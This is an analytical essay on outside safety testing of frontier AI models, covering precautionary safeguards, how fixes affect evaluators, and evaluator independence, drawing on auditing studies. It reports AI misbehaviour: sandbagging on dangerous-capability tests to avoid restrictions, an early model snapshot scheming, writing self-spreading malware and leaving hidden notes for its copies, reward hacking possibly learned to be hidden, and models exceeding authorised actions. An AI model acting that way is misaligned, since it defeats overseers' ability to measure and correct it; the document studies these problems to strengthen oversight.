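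A release safeguard can also have gaps. Anthropic's filters initially covered only biological weapons, although the ASL-3 threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not run its own tests of chemical risk. It relied partly on analysis by the British and American government institutes, neither of which tested Opus 4.1 before release. Both developers also relax some restrictions for vetted users, and a dishonest user might pass the vetting.

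The developer might later remove the safeguard altogether, and false alarms give it a reason to. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, about 63% of the prompts that OpenAI's cyber monitor flagged, and 76% of the answers, were not in the categories it was meant to catch. Once precautionary safeguards are running, proof that the model is dangerous changes little, but convincing evidence that it is harmless could let the developer remove them. A low score from a brief test would be a bad reason to do so, because a poor search is more likely to make a model look harmless than dangerous, and a model may underperform deliberately. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases its written reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

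### Outside testing before and after

If adopting safeguards as a precaution weakened the search for the capability, outside capability testing might shrink after a developer first adopted them. The system cards and SecureBio's reports allow only a rough comparison of testing before and after. Tests that informed a classification count as coming before it.

| Developer and area | Outside capability tests before | Outside capability tests afterwards |
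|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Opus 4: Deloitte, and the US and UK government institutes | Opus 4.1: none reported. A later Claude model: CAISI, with tests aimed at ASL-4 |
| OpenAI, biology | ChatGPT agent: SecureBio, Signature Science and seven invited experts | GPT-5.3-Codex: no outside testers named. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: SecureBio |
| OpenAI, cyber | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: Irregular. GPT-5.3-Codex: Irregular, CAISI and AISI | Astra: too little detail to compare |

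Two of the releases that followed a classification had less outside testing, but the safeguards may not be the reason. Opus 4.1 was a small upgrade, and GPT-5.3-Codex was a coding model that performed much like its predecessors on biology questions. In SecureBio's work with OpenAI, at least, the safeguards did not end the search. In 2026, nine months or more after OpenAI began treating models as High in biology, SecureBio was still measuring biological capability with the filters switched off, and it had better access for GPT-5.6 Sol than before.

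Outside testing of cyber capabilities grew before OpenAI classified a model as High, as one would expect when a model approaches a threshold. In November 2025, OpenAI included Irregular's tests and a section on preparing for High capability in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged that model and its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, to be below High. CAISI did substantial work on GPT-5.3-Codex and found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours on difficult cyber tasks.

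A list of testers does not show how likely they were to detect a capability. An evaluator could appear in two consecutive system cards but have put in half the effort the second time. The ChatGPT agent card gives a few figures on effort, such as about ten hours of manual red-teaming by two SecureBio virologists. It also records a change in behaviour during testing that the number of tests would not show. The agent began answering after one short step instead of a long series of searches, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's.

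So no one has measured how precautionary classification affects evaluators' thoroughness. To do so, researchers would need comparable models, some with safeguards agreed in advance and some without, and a record of the access evaluators had to each model and the time and elicitation effort they put into it. They would also need to know which capabilities each evaluator missed, perhaps by having a second team test the same model more deeply.

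## What happens to testing when fixes are agreed after a finding?

Three cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare the developer's fix with the finding that prompted it. In two of them, the evaluators examined the developer's evidence instead of the model, so the fix was a better report or a better test rather than a safeguard. None of the three can be compared with a similar case in which the evaluator knew that a fix was impossible, so they show ways in which fixes can affect an evaluator's search for problems, but not how large the effect is.

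### A corrected survey at Anthropic

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, whose key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

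Five of the 16 participants did not at first choose the lowest answer, which put the chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR rated this a significant issue, meaning it created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's conclusion. METR also noted, as a minor issue, that Anthropic had slightly overstated the result by leaving out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements.

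METR began its official review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and shared a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two versions. The first assessed Anthropic's report as it stood, and the second left out the two issues above because METR expected Anthropic to correct its wording. When METR published both in May, it sensibly told readers to prefer the first, since the second gave Anthropic credit for corrections it had not yet made. METR promised a further review only if the final text differed in ways that materially affected its opinions.

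The updated version still had four significant issues and three minor ones. The lowest answer on the survey covered everything from 0% to 50%, so the risk could have been serious even if everyone had chosen it. METR knew from its own experiments that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously while humans still chose the direction, a possibility that Anthropic's argument about full automation did not cover. Anthropic would have needed a new survey or a new argument to fix these problems, while the two problems that METR dropped could be fixed with only a few words.

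METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own separate tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research. Without that evidence, METR said, it would probably have requested much more information and might have rated some issues critical. So METR searched less than it might have because of this evidence, not because Anthropic had agreed to corrections. Evidence from public use helps a reviewer, but it arrives too late to inform the decision to release the model.

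METR had recommended tracking earlier signs of faster AI progress, which was one of the remaining gaps, and in November 2026 it published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR used about 11 weeks of access to internal data, along with staff interviews, and estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed within a year. The February findings may not have caused this work. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had started it in anticipation of faster progress.

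### Follow-up questions that found more

METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) provides better evidence that discussing fixes can make a search more thorough. It assessed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by deliberately undermining people's work.

METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may learn to hide it, and people who monitor the reasoning will be falsely reassured. Anthropic first replied that training pressure of this kind had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report.

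An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so METR was still finding problems while Anthropic was correcting others. METR wanted to interview employees to test the company's answers but had spoken to only one by the time it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into each model.

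The pattern recurred in early 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed two drafts of a sabotage report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR still considered several of the later draft's supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

### Better tests for an open-weight model

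In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. It could not recall the model afterwards or stop others from training it further, so before release it trained versions as an attacker might, to comply with harmful requests and to perform better in biology and cybersecurity. It then tested whether these versions reached its High threshold.

Few organisations outside the major developers could have repeated this experiment. OpenAI therefore asked outsiders to review its methods, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang read a draft paper and details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. The draft contained early results for a different model, o4-mini, so the reviewers could influence the experiments on gpt-oss.

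OpenAI limited what outside evaluators could recommend. According to METR (2025), a recommendation had to improve elicitation or add tests, relate to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a weakness in that test might have made a dangerous model look safe. METR asked for checks on the test's reliability and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI added procedures with deliberate errors to the training data. It also introduced a new test, built from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and altered so that the answers were not online. Every model scored below 36.4% on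 it, OpenAI's figure for the 80th percentile of human experts. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after the hostile training.

These fixes made OpenAI more likely to detect a capability if the model had one, so a clean result became more informative. The remedy in the earlier illustration instead changed how much harm followed a finding.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as highly urgent. METR kept its own count for the 17 it made.

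| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI counted nine recommendations as implemented, and one of them probably explains the difference from METR's count. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI listed this as implemented, so a reader with only its account would have thought the problem solved. METR considered it only partly addressed because OpenAI had not published the criteria. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

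OpenAI explained why it had declined three highly urgent recommendations. One reviewer proposed giving the model several attempts at every test and keeping the best result, but OpenAI expected little gain from rerunning everything that way. It declined to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria because no other test measured quite the same skill, and said that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for the release. It also expected a proposed comparison of refusals in open and closed models to reveal little. These are reasonable answers, but the first is a prediction that OpenAI could confirm only by rerunning the tests.

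METR checked the response by comparing the published paper with its own recommendations, not by repeating the experiments. It published its account on 23 October, 11 weeks after OpenAI had released the weights. SecureBio directly tested a hostile version of the model and found that it generally performed better than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model available at the time, but was less reliable than o3.

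### Apollo Research and the early Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot, a version saved during development. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reports that the snapshot schemed and deceived more than any frontier model Apollo had encountered. In some tests, it tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it publicly or internally. Anthropic disclosed this advice in its system card (Fortune, 2025).

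Anthropic wrote in the card that it had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed the results largely, but not entirely, to a fault it already knew about. The snapshot was too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave), and Anthropic had not yet corrected this when Apollo tested it. Anthropic then released a later version of the model.

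Apollo does not appear to have tested that later version before release. Its recommendation applied to an earlier snapshot that customers never received, so Anthropic did not overrule it by releasing Opus 4. But the public had to rely on Anthropic's word that the correction had worked, and Apollo did not get to see whether its alarming result had changed.

METR examined part of this history between August and October 2025, while reviewing the pilot sabotage report. Anthropic allowed it to speak to Apollo about the early version. METR also asked for evidence about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early snapshots, and about what Anthropic had done to reduce it. Anthropic provided evidence, and METR concluded that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. This is reassuring, but the conclusion came months after release, and METR reviewed evidence rather than repeating Apollo's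 tests.

### A realistic fix makes a finding worth more

In all three cases, the evaluators could expect a finding to change something. In the earlier illustration, that expectation gave an evaluator with little chance of stopping a release more reason to search. OpenAI's 14-day rule appealed to reviewers for a similar reason, because they could spend their time on proposals the company might adopt.

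The same rule may direct attention away from problems that take longer to fix. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of seven proposals to improve elicitation but two of six for additional tests. An evaluator that wants its advice adopted could learn to propose adjustments to existing tests instead of new ones. A single review cannot show whether METR or anyone else has done this. METR still pressed OpenAI on its criteria, which the company was reluctant to disclose.

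### Too little time to retest

A finding is less useful if nobody can tell whether the fix worked. In October 2026, CNA reported that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research had found problems affecting OpenAI's production safeguards. According to the report, OpenAI told the testers it had fixed the problems, but they had not verified the fixes.

Even a retest may reveal little if it is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 40% of attempts and a fix only halves that rate, to 20%. An evaluator with time for five attempts would see no misbehaviour about 33% of the time (0.8⁵) and might conclude that the fix had worked completely. With 20 attempts, the chance of seeing none would be about 1% (0.8²⁰).

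An evaluator who expects a poor retest can also have less reason to search thoroughly at first. In case C, a finding triggered a safeguard that removed 80 of the 100 units of harm, and the evaluator searched with a thoroughness of 0.4. If the safeguard works only half the time and the developer releases the model before anyone can check, a finding averts 40 units on average, so thoroughness falls to 0.2. If the evaluator could retest, and the developer would repair any safeguard that failed, the value of a finding would return towards 80. Setting aside days for retesting can therefore encourage a more thorough first search, as long as those days are not taken from the first search.

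Testing earlier leaves more time for repairs, as it did with Opus 4. But training continues after an early test and may introduce new problems or bring back old ones, so the evaluator still needs access to the version the developer intends to release.

### Stopping at the first fixable problem

Remedies before and after a finding are harder to tell apart when a model has more than one dangerous capability. Suppose an evaluator finds one, and the developer responds with a broad safeguard that also removes 80% of the harm from a second capability, which the evaluator has not yet found. The remedy for the second capability then comes before the finding, so the evaluator has much less reason to search for it, as in case B.

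A narrow fix does not have this effect, because it leaves the second capability as harmful as before. The evaluator still has good reason to look for that capability but may not have the time. An evaluator that spends two of its five days confirming a fix has three left for everything else. It may also prefer reporting one problem with an agreed solution to reopening discussions with a developer that is close to launch.

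Evaluators do not always stop this way. METR gave OpenAI 17 recommendations at once, and it raised new issues with Anthropic while the company was correcting earlier ones. But METR was reviewing written arguments over several weeks, and listing more weaknesses in an argument takes little extra work. Finding another capability in a model may require a new test and days of elicitation, so evaluators who test models are probably more tempted to stop.

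### Patching the example

A developer can remove the result an evaluator reported without fixing its cause. The correction to Anthropic's survey is a mild example. Anthropic could report the missing answer accurately, but the lowest answer the survey offered would still have been "below 50%". In the updated review, METR no longer had any issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, although the evidence was no stronger.

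Repairing an AI model after a finding can make the next search harder. Models sometimes learn reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic trained Opus 4 against the instances it caught, which might also have taught the model to hide the behaviour. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic offered evidence against this. The model's written mentions of reward hacking had declined at the same rate as the hacks in its code, and Anthropic would have expected the mentions to decline faster if the model had been learning to conceal them. METR reviewed the report and was not convinced, because it is not obvious what rates to expect from a model that is learning to hide. It wanted Anthropic to take the concern more seriously, though it thought Opus 4's limited abilities made serious concealment unlikely.

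If a developer trains a model on the failures an evaluator reported, the model will tend to do better on the same test even if the cause of those failures remains. A new test is more informative. For gpt-oss, where the concern was a misleadingly low score, OpenAI's new laboratory test checked whether the model also did poorly on mistakes it could not have seen before. For Opus 4, the equivalent would have been for Apollo to design new situations in which deception might be advantageous, and to keep them from Anthropic until the final version was ready.

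### When the answer is no release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had instead shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's decision shows that a finding can stop a release even at a company under heavy commercial pressure. If evaluators come to expect such decisions, they have more reason to search, as in case A. But OpenAI acted on its own tests, two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when another incident would have been especially damaging. An outside evaluator cannot assume that its findings would have the same effect.

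The type of problem may have mattered too. A developer can put a filter in front of a model that knows too much about pathogens, but a filter is a less obvious fix for a model that exceeds its instructions while using tools for someone. OpenAI may also release a later version once it believes it has corrected the behaviour, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Outside evaluators would then need enough time to test that version themselves and find out whether the model had stopped exceeding its authority in general or only in the tests OpenAI used.

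## Does being chosen and paid by the developer make evaluators less thorough?

An evaluator that wants to check whether a fix worked needs the developer to invite it back, and the developer may also be paying for the visit. In the earlier illustration, this kind of dependence gave the evaluator more to lose from making a finding, so it searched less. Dependence could also lead an evaluator to search properly but leave some of its findings out of the report, or to report everything but accept a weaker safeguard than the problem calls for.

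These effects reinforce one another. In case A of the illustration, a finding stops release, thoroughness is 0.5 and expected harm is 10. If the evaluator stayed as thorough but suppressed 40% of its findings, expected harm would be 14. But an evaluator that expects to suppress that many findings has less reason to search, so its thoroughness would fall to 0.3 and expected harm would rise to 16.4. If each reported finding also led only to a safeguard that removed half the harm, thoroughness would fall to 0.15 and expected harm would reach 19.1, close to the 20 the public would face with no evaluator.

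### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the examiner comes from pollution audits of factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, recommends improvements, and sends the report to the plant and the state regulator.

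The system had strong formal protections. The regulator could decertify an auditor for filing inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants that disclosed a price reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500). The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. They concluded that auditors often did not take all the required measurements.

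The study covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left 240 in the usual one. In the reformed system, they randomly assigned each plant an auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

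Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants in the usual system, whose auditors did not know this could happen. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just within the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
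| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The reform removed most of the false reports.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the reformed terms. So the reform changed how the same firms reported and did not merely attract more honest ones. The same comparison using the gap between audits and back-checks gave an estimated effect about half the size of the original under-reporting,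 but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

The reform also reduced pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reformed group about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The dirtiest plants cut back the most, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the usual system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

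The plants had reason to care about an honest report. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to roughly a tenth of them, and it reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. Few AI evaluators are backed by a regulator that would act on their findings, so making them more honest might change developers' behaviour less than it changed the plants'.

### What the experiment cannot separate

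The reform made several changes at once, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also expected the changes to depend on each other. If a central pool paid auditors but plants could still choose them, plants would look for lenient ones. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work. And if nobody checked the readings, a plant could undo the effect of a higher fee with a side payment.

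When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group, interrupting a downward trend. This suggests that rewarding accuracy had an effect of its own, but every auditor in the reformed system moved to the new pay at the same time, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how the trend would have continued. The evidence that back-checks had an effect is more tentative. Audit firms with a recently back-checked client reported more accurately at plants in the usual system, perhaps because they now thought a check was possible there too.

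It is also hard to tell how much of the false reporting came from auditors who never took a measurement. A back-check can show that a reading was wrong, but not whether the auditor measured the pollution and hid it or made up a number. Some auditors probably took no measurements, because the back-checks for airborne particles in the usual system found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor who had measured a very clean plant would have had no reason to report that it barely passed. The researchers suggest that writing down a narrow pass was cheaper than taking and documenting a proper sample.

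The higher fee alone did not solve this. The researchers estimate that doing the work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it, while the reform raised the average payment by only 21,000. An auditor who cared only about this year's profit would have taken the fee and kept inventing numbers, unless it feared the back-checks or expected accuracy to affect its income. Similarly, a large budget for evaluating AI models does not guarantee a thorough search.

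The experiment examined how auditors searched and reported, but not whether they recommended weaker improvements to plants that paid them.

Pollution is also easier to check than an AI model. Auditors and back-checkers measured the same substances with the same methods against a fixed limit. If a second AI evaluator also fails to find a dangerous capability, it might just be as bad at elicitation as the first. An evaluator that does fewer audits is also less likely to be back-checked. An audit team in Gujarat could cover up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified its results at all of them, and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one false result would be checked is about 96%. For an AI evaluator that tested three models a year, the chance would be 49%.

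### Negotiating the accounts

Company auditors and their clients often negotiate the content of a report. Antle and Nalebuff (1991), in *Conservatism and Auditor-Client Negotiations*, treat a company's published accounts as a joint statement by the auditor and the managers. In their model, the auditor proposes an income figure based on an imperfect estimate. The client, who knows more, can accept it or object, and an objection leads to more auditing.

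An invented example shows why this affects both the reported figure and the amount of auditing. Suppose the auditor thinks profit is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120. The client knows the true profit, wants to report the highest profit possible, and loses nothing by objecting. Further auditing reveals the true profit.

| Auditor's opening figure | Chance the client objects and the auditor does more work | Average overstatement when the client accepts |
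|---|---|---|
| 90 | 75% | 5 |
| 100 | 50% | 10 |
| 110 | 25% | 15 |

If the auditor opens at 100, its best guess, only clients whose true profit is 100 or less accept, so the published figure is too high whenever the client agrees to it. An auditor who understands this opens with a lower figure, which is the conservatism in the paper's title. The lower figure leads to more objections and more auditing. An auditor anxious to keep the client, or working for a fixed fee, might prefer to open at 110 and do less work. The client's influence over the auditor's next contract would then reduce the amount of auditing, even if no one lied.

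In this kind of negotiation, the client draws attention only to errors that hurt it. A developer will similarly object to a draft report that exaggerates what its model can do, and the evaluator may run more tests in response. If the evaluator has missed a capability, a developer that knows about it has little reason to say so. Discussing drafts with developers is therefore a good way to catch false alarms but not missed capabilities. An evaluator could instead start by provisionally assuming that a model has the capability and leave the developer to show otherwise. The precautionary classifications of 2025 and 2026 were somewhat similar, except that the developers adopted them themselves.

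Auditors let some problems stand after finding them. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from Auditors about Managers' and Auditors' Earnings Management Decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms to recall occasions when they believed a client was trying to manipulate its earnings. The auditors described 515 attempts. They were more likely to require a correction when they considered the amount material and when the client was small, and less likely when the client had carefully arranged a transaction to satisfy a precise rule.

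The difference between small and large clients is consistent with auditors fearing the loss of big fees, although large clients may also employ people who are better at defending their accounts. The survey covered only attempts that auditors had noticed, so it can't show whether they examined large clients less thoroughly. But it does show that auditors can find a problem and still not insist on a correction.

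The result about precise rules raises a concern for AI evaluation because a developer that knows exactly which test score triggers stronger safeguards could adjust a model to score just below it. An evaluator might then find it harder to object, even if the danger were much the same.

### Changing the product until it earns the grade

Credit-rating agencies faced this problem on a large scale before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans or bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold claims on the income in slices. The top slice was paid first, so it was safe as long as the slices beneath it were large enough to absorb losses. Issuers wanted the highest rating, AAA, for as much of each deal as possible, and they paid the agencies that awarded it.

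An issuer whose deal fell short of the rating it wanted could change the deal. Suppose an agency's model supports a AAA rating for a top slice of 70 out of every 100 dollars, but the issuer had hoped for 75. The issuer can openly shrink the slice to 70, which makes it safer by leaving a cushion of 30. But the issuer could also press the agency to give the larger slice a AAA rating with a cushion of only 25.

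*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) found evidence of this second outcome in 916 CDOs. A leading agency often made adjustments beyond its main model that allowed larger AAA slices. The adjustments were largest for deals where the model supported the smallest AAA slices, and deals with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated deals met only the agency's default-rate standard for AA, the next grade down.

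An agency can give way like this even when some of its staff have reached a more accurate judgement. Duflo and colleagues describe a study by Griffin and Tang of CDO ratings at a single agency, where the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that handled new business. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. These results point to weak reporting and weak remedies rather than too little searching, since one team at the first agency had already reached a more accurate judgement.

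AI developers can also alter a product until it scores well. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) report that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, before it released Llama 4. They cite simulations in which testing 20 versions raised the expected best score by about 50 points. Repeated testing alone can produce part of such a gain. If ten versions are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, the highest of their scores will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level.

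A developer wants a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities, so it would keep the lowest of several results. If it tests many versions of a safeguard and shows the evaluator only the one with the best refusal rate, that rate may reflect luck as well as improvement. Testing that version again, with a test the developer had not used to choose it, would distinguish the two.

### A simulation of a captured evaluator

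Dave and colleagues also simulated what might happen if an evaluator's income depended on the companies it ranked. Their simulated market runs for 40 rounds and includes six AI companies, consumers, investors, news media, a regulator and an evaluator. In the version with a captured evaluator, companies pay for each submission, choose how many to make, and keep their best score. Those that pay also get some advance information about how new tests will be scored.

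The simulation used 30 random starting points when fixed rules governed the companies' decisions, but only two when language models made the strategic decisions. Each of those two was paired with a run in which the evaluator was not captured.

| Effect of capturing the evaluator | Fixed rules (30 runs) | Language models (2 pairs of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Market concentration, on a scale where 1 is a monopoly | Up 0.041 | Down 0.029 |
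| Gap between published scores and how well models served users | Not reported | Wider by 0.010 |
| Average share of companies' budgets spent on safety | Not reported | Down 0.011 |

The two methods give different answers about whether capture concentrates the market, and neither result is secure. Even with 30 runs, a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.20). The gap between scores and users' experience widened in both language-model pairs, as expected when companies can pay for more attempts, but two pairs can at most suggest the direction of the effect. Dave and colleagues also removed the usual delay in reporting scores to show the mechanism at its strongest.

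The simulation offers no evidence about thoroughness because the simulated evaluator never decides how hard to search. The evaluator's scores become less informative because companies can buy extra attempts and early information. This illustrates how payment can distort results even if the evaluator does its own work well.

### Who pays AI evaluators

AI evaluators had several funding arrangements by late 2026. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, and it took none from OpenAI for its report on the attack on Hugging Face. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. With that much money from other sources, METR can turn down an evaluation or publish an unwelcome result and still pay its staff.

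In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead work that includes testing models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work, which it justified by the importance and urgency of the task. It acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

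Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help large organisations adopt Claude, and Anthropic (2025) expected about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on it. An evaluation that damaged Claude's reputation could therefore cost Accenture much more than its evaluation contract. If Accenture's evaluators take this into account, the private cost of a damaging finding includes the consulting income Accenture could lose.

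Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, had a similar conflict. Koivula and Tlaie recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that it earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. The comparison has limits, because Accenture has many other clients and a large firm can survive losing one more easily than a small evaluator can. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the agreement is not exclusive, so Anthropic will use other evaluators and Accenture will work with other developers. A second evaluator could expose what Accenture missed, which would give Accenture a reason to be careful. But other developers could also see how Accenture treats a client, and some might prefer a lenient firm.

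On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The letter set three minimum conditions, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator "should not have other significant commercial business with them", and it should not accept payment or any other reward that depends on its findings.

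Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* drew attention to the conflict between the second condition and Accenture's existing partnership. A joint business group on this scale seems hard to call insignificant. Nothing in Anthropic's announcement suggests that Accenture's fee depends on what it finds, so the arrangement may well satisfy the condition on payment. But a ban on fees that depend on findings covers only the current contract. In Gujarat, an auditor who agreed a price in advance could still have reason to please the plant, because the plant would decide whether to hire it again.

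Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, run by a nonprofit, that would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on the figures they used in July 2025, a leading company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Evaluators would rotate away from a company after a set period.

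Koivula and Tlaie's plan resembles the central payment and outside assignment in Gujarat. They also mention having someone else check the work, but propose nothing as definite as a 20% back-check or pay for accuracy, so the Gujarat results only partially support their plan. Developers as a group would still supply most of the money. No single company could dismiss an evaluator it disliked, but all of them might welcome an undemanding fund.

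### Unpaid evaluators and access

Some critics argue that evaluation organisations end up serving developers even without taking fees from them. On this view, charities or taxpayers pay for the tests, developers advertise the partnership, and no evaluator can make a developer do anything in return. The critics also object that outsiders have to prove a model is dangerous, when developers ought to prove it is safe. They point out that staff move between evaluators and developers, so the two may share friends, career prospects and blind spots.

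David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. According to The Straits Times, METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That reply addresses funding but not social ties. Even if everyone involved is honest, an evaluator trained at a developer might share the assumptions of the developer's own team, and so think of the same tests and overlook the same dangers.

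Defenders of evaluation reply that lawmakers will find it easier to require outside testing if competent evaluators already exist. They also value experience inside AI companies, much as financial regulators need people who understand banks. Both are reasonable arguments for having evaluators, but a useful evaluator can still search less thoroughly than it would if it were independent.

An evaluator that refuses payment from developers still depends on them for access to their models. METR discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which let it use their models for free. Its website lists 22 risk assessments published between March 2023 and September 2026 and marks 19 of them as partnerships with companies. METR carried out the other three without any company involvement, and all of them concerned DeepSeek or Qwen models, whose weights anyone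 could download. An evaluator can test such models even if the developer dislikes its conclusions.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the question is whether an evaluator will suffer consequences for an unfavourable report. Losing access could harm a nonprofit as much as losing a contract would harm a company, because the nonprofit could no longer do the work its donors support.

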